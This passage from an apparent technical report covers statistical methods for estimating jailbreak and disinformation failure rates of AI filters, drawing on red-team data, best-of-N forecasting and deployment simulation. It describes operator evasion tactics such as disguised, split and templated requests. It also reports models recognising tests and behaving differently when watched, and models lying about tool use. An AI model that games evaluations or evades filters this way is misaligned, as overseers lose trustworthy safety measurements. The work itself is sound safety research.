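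Guerdan and colleagues' doubly robust method still assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics, looking at the same content, would give the same ratings in both populations. For red-teaming, this is the condition of equal failure rates within types. If operators are more skilled than the crowd in ways that nobody recorded, both programs are trained on data from the wrong people, and the method can't correct them.

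If the provider shares the full text of the reference requests, the auditor can send them to the model and have experts label the answers. With 100 independent requests, the standard error would be 4.8 percentage points. That is larger than the weighted crowd estimate's, but this method doesn't require assuming that the crowd is as skilled as the operators. Comparing the two estimates would help check that assumption.

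### Types that nobody tested

When operators use a type of request that is missing from the data, reweighting cannot supply the missing results. The auditor can still calculate upper and lower limits on the overall failure rate, since the rate for that type must lie between 0% and 100%.

Suppose that 20% of operators' requests ask the model to rewrite genuine news stories with a political slant, and that no one in the crowd tried this. The other 80% have the same mix of overt and disguised requests as before, so their failure rate is 36.5%. The overall failure rate is then between 0.8 × 36.5% = 29%, if the filter stops every rewriting request, and 29% + 20% = 49%, if it stops none.

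The gap between the limits equals the share of the untested type, no matter how many prompts of other types the auditor collects. Adding the usual margin for sampling error in the 1,000 crowd prompts widens the range to about 24% to 54%.

Specialists may be able to narrow the range. If they are confident that the filter fails on 20% to 70% of rewriting requests, the limits before sampling error become 33% and 43%. They need a reason for that confidence, such as results from a similar filter. Testing the filter on rewriting requests is usually better. If someone sends 50 independent rewriting requests and the filter fails on half, the remaining uncertainty about these requests raises the standard error of the overall rate only from 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Testing 50 rewriting requests therefore improves the estimate more than testing any number of additional overt requests.

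### When operators are more or less skilled

The assumption of equal failure rates within types is unlikely to be exactly true. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a language model rewrote each harmful query in 25 ways, and the rewrites sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two disguised requests for the same article could therefore have very different chances of success.

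A sensitivity analysis shows how much this could change the result. Let k be the operators' odds of success divided by the crowd's odds on the same type of request. At k = 1 they are equally successful. At k = 2, a crowd success rate of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, becomes odds of 4 to 3 for operators, a rate of 57%. Applying the same k to both types gives:

| k | Overt | Disguised | Operators' failure rate |
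|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 25% | 22.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 36.5% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 50% | 45.7% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 57% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 67% | 61.4% |

The data on crowd prompts can't show which row is right. Operators may have tested their templates for weeks, which would put k above 1, or they may be office staff with no interest in jailbreaks while the crowd are enthusiasts, which would put k below 1. Paired tests with experts, like those in the previous section, give some idea of how much skill can matter, although experts also differ from operators.

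An auditor can also calculate how large k must be to overturn a conclusion. The 36.5% estimate supports the claim that the filter stops most of the operators' requests, and that claim holds until k reaches about 1.8. If specialists think operators could easily have twice the crowd's odds, the auditor shouldn't make the claim.

Uncertainty about skill adds to uncertainty about the shares. If the disguised share could be anywhere from 70% to 95% and k anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the failure rate could be anywhere from 18% to 55%, before accounting for sampling error. This range covers the results the auditor can't rule out under those assumptions. It is not a confidence interval, because nobody knows how probable each combination of share and k is.

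### Operators who react to the filter

Importance weights reflect what operators sent during some past period, but operators tend to shift toward requests that have worked, even if the filter stays the same. If they reuse each type of request in proportion to its past successes, the share of disguised requests in the example rises from 90% to 98.6%, and the failure rate rises from 36.5% to 39.5%.

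Weights age faster when the developer improves the filter. Suppose that an update cuts the failure rate on disguised requests from 40% to 10%. With the old weights, the new overall rate is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.5%, a large improvement on 36.5%. But operators can also split an article into several harmless-looking tasks, and the filter misses 60% of those requests. They rarely bothered before because splitting takes longer and disguised requests worked well enough. If half of the disguised requests now become split ones, the shares are 10% overt, 45% disguised and 45% split, and the failure rate is

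0.10 × 5% + 0.45 × 10% + 0.45 × 60% = 32%

The update has helped much less than the old weights suggest. If all the disguised requests become split ones, the failure rate is 54.5%, higher than before the update. Each article would still take operators more work, but the failure rate per request does not measure this.

This also weakens the argument that biased data can track trends. If the crowd keeps sending the same prompts after the update, the filter's failure rate on those prompts will fall sharply while its rate on the operators' prompts hardly changes. A crowd exercise therefore measures progress least reliably just after a major change to the filter, when the developer most wants to measure it.

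The auditor can't predict exactly how operators will react, but can calculate the failure rate for several plausible reactions. In the example, the rate ranges from 9.5% if nobody switches to 54.5% if everyone using disguised requests does. To do this, the auditor has to test request types that operators seldom use yet, especially those that would become attractive if an easier method stopped working. Expert red-teamers can help by trying to get around the update as an operator would. The auditor should also date the weights and publish the failure rate for each request type, so that others can recalculate the overall rate when new evidence about operators appears.

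## Repeated attempts and rare failures

The reweighted estimate measures the chance that an operator's request succeeds on one try, but not the chance that it succeeds within a thousand tries. When a test finds no failures, the estimate also provides little information about how low the failure rate is.

### When a test finds no failures

If a filter stops all n harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

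In Anthropic's election tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 300 harmful requests, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. At that upper bound, 10,000 similar requests would produce an average of 100 harmful answers. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 requests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the judge misses no failures and that the requests are independent. If the judge catches only 81% of failures, the bound for 300 requests rises from 1% to 1.2%. If a few people wrote the requests and the design effect is 4.8, the 300 requests count as about 63 independent ones, and the bound is nearly 5%.

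Most tests sample one answer per request, so they can miss failures that appear on later tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

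Some of those late failures may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. An expert should therefore read the flagged answers for any request that seems to produce a harmful answer only once in thousands of tries.

### Why the average is not enough

As explained earlier, filters with the same average failure rate on single tries can perform very differently against persistent operators, depending on how the chance of failure varies between goals. The table shows three invented filters that all fail on 10% of single tries, and the share of goals on which an operator succeeds at least once:

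| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 10% chance | Chances vary smoothly | One goal in ten always succeeds, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

For a given average chance of success per attempt, repeated attempts help most when all goals are equally difficult. They help less when difficulty varies, because the operator achieves the easy goals early and spends the remaining attempts on hard ones.

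The average chance of success is enough to estimate the risk from an operator who doesn't care which goal succeeds, such as a network that will post any false story about an election. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both this case and repeated tries at a single goal. If each try has a new, randomly chosen goal, every try has a 10% chance of success, and ten tries succeed at least once 65% of the time with any of the three filters. A network that needs a particular false polling date for a particular town has to keep trying the same goal, so its success depends on how the chances vary between goals.

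### Forecasting a thousand tries from a hundred

The method that Feng and colleagues propose, SABER, estimates this variation from a small number of tries and uses it to forecast success after many more. It assumes that the goals' chances of success θ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

The average chance is α / (α + β). A small α means that many goals have a chance close to zero. The middle column of the table uses α = 0.4 and β = 3.6.

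An operator fails N times in a row on a goal with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that are still unbroken after N tries, which for large N is approximately

unbroken share = C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β but not on N. The larger α is, the faster the unbroken share falls. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formulas are consistent.)

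To estimate α, the auditor makes n tries at each goal and counts the successes. SABER then chooses the α and β that make all the observed counts most probable, which allows for luck in each count. Using the observed share of successes as each goal's true chance would ignore that luck. The forecast would then treat a goal with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable, but by the rule of three, its true chance could be as high as 3%. At 3%, at least one of a thousand tries would almost certainly succeed.

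The most accurate version of SABER in most of the tests also uses the measured attack success rate after n tries, ASR@n, which is the share of goals on which the judge counted at least one success. Since the unbroken share is C × n^(−α) after n tries and C × N^(−α) after N, dividing one by the other removes C:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

In an invented example, 50% of goals succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.5 × (1/10)^0.4, or 80%. If α is between 0.3 and 0.5, the forecast ranges from 75% to 84%. By the same formula, reaching a 90% success rate would take about 5,600 tries per goal, and reaching 95% would take about 32,000.

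Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three automatic attackers, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the twelve combinations, then forecast success at 1,000 attempts from random samples of 100. The results table gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. The abstract also gives 1.66, but the introduction gives 1.25 and the text about a chart gives 1.8 for the same setting. The table's twelve rows average 1.66, so that is the figure to use.

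SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test. In every combination, the true success rate at 1,000 tries was above 72%, so the experiment provides no evidence about filters that rarely fail. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine combinations. Of the other three, one had the 6-point error, and SABER forecast the other two well.

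Some goals may be impossible, for example because a classifier always blocks them. The Beta distribution doesn't allow for this, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that gives a share of goals a success chance of exactly zero. If 30% of the goals in the invented example were impossible and α stayed at 0.4 for the rest, the forecast for 1,000 tries would be 62% instead of 80%. A hundred tries per goal can't show which forecast is right, because an impossible goal and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance will usually both show no successes.

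An auditor with a fixed budget should generally try many goals a moderate number of times. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten tries at each of 1,000 goals.

### Operators who need reliable output

SABER forecasts how often an operator gets at least one success per goal, but an unattended program may need nearly every request to work. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter measure of reliability that counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed. If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability pᵏ, and the rate for a set of goals is the average of pᵏ.

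This measure reverses the order of the three invented filters. With the filter in the right-hand column, attempts succeed ten times in a row for a tenth of goals, so an operator who finds one of these goals can reliably get output from it. The rate is about 0.04% with the middle filter and almost zero with the left-hand one. The right-hand filter is therefore the best of the three against someone who needs a single success on a given goal, but the worst against someone who needs reliable output and can choose among goals.

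Requiring every attempt to succeed is usually too strict a measure of how much usable text an operator gets. If a template works 60% of the time, all ten of ten requests succeed only 0.6% of the time, but they yield six usable texts on average. A program that discards refusals would need about 1.7 requests per usable text. The strict measure is more appropriate for a task whose steps all have to work. If writing an article, translating it and producing comments each succeed 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 51% of the time. If the operator can try each step up to three times, that rises to 98%.

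Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attack methods on five open models and found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. The fall disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects unstable verdicts and doesn't measure how reliably an operator could get harmful text. In an example based on theirs, seven of ten answers are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with each borderline answer having a 50% chance of a harmful verdict each time it is judged. A single round of judging gives an average success rate of 85%, and requiring ten harmful verdicts gives 70% for the same answers. A judge without randomness would give the same rate each time, but it could still be wrong about the borderline answers every time.

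### Forecasting the worst request

A filter may face far more requests after release than in any test, and the wording of some will be unusually effective at getting past it. An operator who finds such a wording can reuse it as a template. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a test of a few hundred requests to forecast how effective the best wording will be among many thousands.

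They first estimate each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer when it receives that request. They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and look only at the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

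log(share of requests above the score) = a × score + b

The method fits a and b to the ten requests and extends the line to rarer ones. As a result, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this invented example, simplified to two measured points, the factor is 2/3:

| Number of requests | Highest chance of failure |
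|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (10⁻³), measured |
| 1,000 | 1% (10⁻²), measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (10⁻¹·³³), forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% (10⁻⁰·⁸⁹), forecast |

The forecast depends heavily on a few requests. If the highest chance among 1,000 requests had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 would be 4.4%. The actual method reduces this problem by fitting ten points, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which requests happened to be in the test.

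The main tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred, but not 2% from 10%. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

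Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's probabilities. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

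The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test set, and the same automatic process wrote both the test requests and the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts hold when the kind of request changes or when operators adapt to the filter. An auditor could use the method to forecast what happens when people send many more requests like the crowd's, but it can't correct for operators sending different kinds of requests.

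### Estimating a chance of 1 in 10,000

Forecasts of this kind need the probability that each request produces a failure, which takes many samples to measure when failures are rare. If a request produces disinformation once in 10,000 answers, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. If none appears, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

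*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost with importance sampling. The researchers sample answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful text more often, then weight each answer to undo the alteration. (These weights apply to a model's answers, unlike the earlier importance weights, which apply to types of request.) The estimate from k samples is

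failure probability = (1 / k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the real model / probability under the altered model)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the real model's answers is harmful, compared with 1 in 5 of the altered model's. Suppose also that every harmful answer is less likely under the real model by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If 100 of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, the estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

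The weights vary from answer to answer, and a few large ones can dominate the result. The researchers therefore chose an altered model that stays close to the original, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Their comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because their benchmark of 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only about one failure at that rate.

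A judge's false alarms can distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. If the judge flags one harmless answer with a weight of 1 among the 500, it raises the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, 20 times the true rate. Experts should check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it through a public API. The researchers tested models without surrounding classifiers, on single-message requests. A developer could bring the estimate closer to the full filter's failure rate by running its output classifiers on the sampled answers and counting only the harmful ones that would get through.

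An accurate probability for one request is little help in predicting the results for reworded versions of it. To forecast the worst case for unseen wordings, the researchers measured 30% of 7,725 rewordings and compared their predictions with results from the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the split was random, so nearly all of the 309 original requests had rewordings in both parts. Results for a new request would be harder to predict.

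### Measuring effort instead of tries

Counting attempts treats a quick retry the same as a day spent on a new approach. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures effort in time instead. It describes how a hypothetical developer could make a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit) for an AI assistant. The paper contains no measured data, and it concerns novices trying to cause large-scale harm rather than disinformation operators.

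The developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Each red-teamer tries to get the model to fulfill as many of them as possible, in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards) and plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent. This produces an *evasion cost curve* for each red-teamer. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer times.

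The shape of the curve matters for disinformation because operators reuse prompts that work. Suppose a red-teamer spends ten hours finding a template that gets through the filter, and each article then takes six minutes instead of the 30 it would take without the model. The template saves 24 minutes per article, so the operator has to produce 25 articles to recover the ten hours. The filter would deter someone who wants five articles but not a network that publishes thousands. An operator who can get similar text from an unfiltered model would compare the effort with using that model instead, and might not try to get past the filter at all.

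Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. The time added for each ban is based on how long a second red team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If the operator in the example would be banned three times and needs two hours to recover from each ban, the fixed time requirement rises from 10 hours to 16, and the break-even point rises from 25 articles to 40.

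### Bans, learning and filter updates

The rule of three, SABER and the formula for success in every attempt all assume that tries are independent and have a constant chance of success. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describes independence as a practical approximation and warns that correlated answers would make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Real operators also face bans, learn from failures and encounter new versions of the filter.

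Bans limit the number of tries. Suppose that each try at a goal has a 1% chance of success and each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

Without bans, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 63%, and an operator who kept trying would eventually succeed. But an operator can get around bans by opening more accounts. With 29 accounts, the number the operator in Bangladesh used, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%, assuming the provider doesn't link the accounts and ban them together. The benefit of banning accounts therefore depends largely on how well the provider detects that they belong to the same person.

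Learning has the opposite effect. If each try has a constant 1% chance of success, at least one of ten tries succeeds 10% of the time. If the operator improves the request after each refusal, so that the chance rises by one percentage point per try, this figure is 43%. SABER would miss this improvement if the auditor fitted it to repeated tries by an attacker that never learns. Operators also reuse successful wordings for other goals, so successes across goals come in bursts.

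A filter update can end such a burst of attempts. In the SABER example, 50% of goals succeed within 100 tries and the forecast for 1,000 is 80%. If an update stops the attack after 200 tries, only 62% of goals will have succeeded. The forecast for 1,000 tries would then apply only to the old filter, and the auditor would need new data to estimate α for the updated one.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer adds new jailbreaks to the training data and updates its models every 24 hours. A red team keeps searching for weaknesses after release, partly by following new methods on social media and black markets, and the developer responds before the estimated risk exceeds its limit. Repeating the time measurement after each update would show how much the update helped. Suppose an update blocks the template in the earlier example. If the red-teamer finds a replacement in one hour, producing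 25 articles takes 13.5 hours instead of 12.5. If finding a replacement takes ten hours, the total is 22.5 hours, and an operator would save time by writing the articles without the model.

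## Comparing forecasts with what deployed models did

A developer can check a pre-release estimate by measuring the failure rate again after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for several versions of GPT-5. They also tested whether a developer can convert scores on deliberately difficult prompts into real failure rates, which is close to what an auditor hopes to do with red-team data. Their study did not cover disinformation, but it shows how the conversion can go wrong.

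### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, regenerates answers in conversations that people have already had with an older model. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers drew random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer.

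An automated audit searched the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers for 20 known kinds, including harassment, extremism and lying about the use of tools. The forecast for each category was the share of answers it flagged. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the resulting rates with the forecasts.

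The prefixes come from ordinary use, so each kind of request appears at about its real frequency, and there is no need to estimate importance weights. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

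### Converting scores on hard prompts

OpenAI's regular safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI introduced tests of this kind because its recent models scored almost perfectly on the older tests. Like red-team prompts, these prompts produce far more failures than ordinary use does. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, but graders flagged only 0.063% of its answers in ordinary use for harassment.

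The first rate is about 330 times the second. The ratio is about 60 for sexual content and 1,200 for graphic violence, so an auditor can't divide every test score by 330. The ratio depends on how hard the test prompts are and how often people request that kind of content.

Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each category:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

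The forecast for GPT-5.4 used its test score in the formula, with α and β estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If α is 1, a model that fails on twice as many hard prompts should also fail twice as often in real use. Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns and leave almost no way to check whether a straight line is right.

For sexual content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about half the real rate. The three earlier models failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the hard prompts, and their real rates were 69, 53 and 89 per 100,000 answers. Real rates fell as test failure rates rose, so the fitted α is about −1. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the prompts, which gave a forecast of 54 per 100,000, but the real rate was 110.

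A failure count of zero causes a different problem, because its logarithm is infinite. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the researchers added half a failure to each count. This gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

The table compares forecasts for the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts. All columns except the first two give flagged answers per 100,000.

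| Category | Failed hard prompts | Forecast from hard prompts | Simulation | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
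| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

### How close the forecasts came

A developer may only want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Over the three releases, 13 real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, the gap narrows to 9 of 10 versus 7 of 10. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right in 20 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

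To compare the forecast rates themselves, the researchers used a score based on how improbable the real counts would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and K flagged answers out of N, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. An error of the same proportion costs more in a common category than in a rare one.

On this score, the simulation did better than the converted Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories, and a one-sided test on the average difference gave p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results. The correction weakened their case. Before it, the simulation did better in eight categories, with p = 0.006. More than half of the simulation's remaining advantage comes from extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the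 two categories where GPT-5.4 did not fail on any hard prompts. A larger set of prompts might have removed much of that advantage.

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198. Developers can't fully exploit this advantage because they don't know in advance which rates will change.

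The last model's rate also has a better average published score than the converted Challenging Prompts across the nine categories in the table. Fitting hard-prompt results to real rates therefore gave worse forecasts than ignoring the hard prompts. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to calibrate red-team data the same way, although a fit based on more than three models could do better.

The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched those in real use, any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation.

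Most of the largest errors were of this kind. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software used in ChatGPT. A disinformation forecast could go wrong in a similar way if the simulation left out one layer of the safety filter.

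OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The forecasts and real rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are many times as common as others, so forecasts that got only the rough order of magnitude right would also correlate strongly.

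The real rates also change over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The main GPT-5.4 comparison used a two-week period that began a week after release, and a forecast that was accurate for those weeks might have been inaccurate a month later.

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that graders would flag about 8.6 in 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for harassment. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4 in 100,000, but the simulation pipeline had since changed significantly, so the two figures don't show a sevenfold improvement. For the same reason, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It did rerun GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and found a median error of a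 factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but it doesn't include errors caused by users changing their requests.

### Using public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to publish their chats in exchange for free access. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

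*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), reports larger errors for the categories that involve misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. Its average error is 3.6 times when the grader can read the model's private reasoning and 4.0 times when it can't, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 in Williams and colleagues' paper. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they analysed five models instead of three. Their list of categories also differs slightly, which may contribute to the gap. The 2.44 figure also covers disallowed content, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.6.

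A single forecast can also be much further off than the average error. In the post's data, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so when the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be 1 or 100. Errors were much larger for categories involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

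The lack of private reasoning might matter less for disinformation, because the graders for disallowed content don't rely on it. The choice of users is a bigger problem, because disinformation operators have reason not to volunteer their conversations for publication, although some may have done so for free access to GPT-4.

The same WildChat prompts can also be used to test models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned answers. Eleven of those models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial test conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

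Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as how often a model invents facts, so their agreement doesn't show that either measures resistance to misuse. They also acknowledge that their OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of simulated conversations over most safety tests is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated ones.

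The evaluations covered scheming, coding, mathematics and similar subjects, and many were easy to recognize as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions. Crowd prompts about disinformation may look more natural. However, in many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were informally trying out what the model could do, and crowd red-teamers do much the same.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to being in an alignment test in 27% of transcripts from the scheming tests, 1.2% of transcripts from tests of cheating on tasks, and 0.02% of real conversations. A monitoring model rated, from 0 to 4, how much this awareness influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average rating was 1.14 in the scheming tests and below 0.001 in real use. These ratings rely on GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which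 may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, red-team data will underestimate the failure rate. In an invented example, a model fails on 10% of disinformation requests that it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of red-team prompts, the measured failure rate is

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%

although operators with equivalent requests would succeed 10% of the time. More prompts of the same kind would not reveal the error, and neither would better labels. The error can also go the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that models may behave carelessly because they mistakenly believe they are in a toy environment.

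Newer models may make the problem worse by recognising tests more often. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. A mix of other models produced those records, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples in its own tests, depending on how much reasoning the model used. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had little time.

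An auditor could look for effects of test recognition by pursuing the same disinformation goals in isolated red-team prompts and in continuations of realistic conversations about, say, a campaign's social media accounts. Test recognition could explain a difference in failure rates, but so could the extra context, which might make a request easier or harder to refuse.

### Why this does not settle the question for disinformation

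Disinformation is not among the 20 categories in the study or the 19 in the companion post. "Fabricated facts" covers cases where the model presents something as true after its own reasoning indicated otherwise. It doesn't cover an operator's request for a false story, because the model isn't deceiving the operator. "Non-violent wrongdoing" might include a fake polling notice where publishing one is illegal, and "extremism" includes propaganda for extremist causes, but neither category would cover most of the work described in the threat reports.

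The study also leaves out much of the traffic in which operators are likely to appear. It excludes API requests, so it would miss anyone using an automated program to send them. It also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who opt out of having their data used to improve OpenAI's models. Operators who want to hide have good reason to opt out. The rates therefore cover only part of ChatGPT use, and the failure rate could be quite different in the rest.

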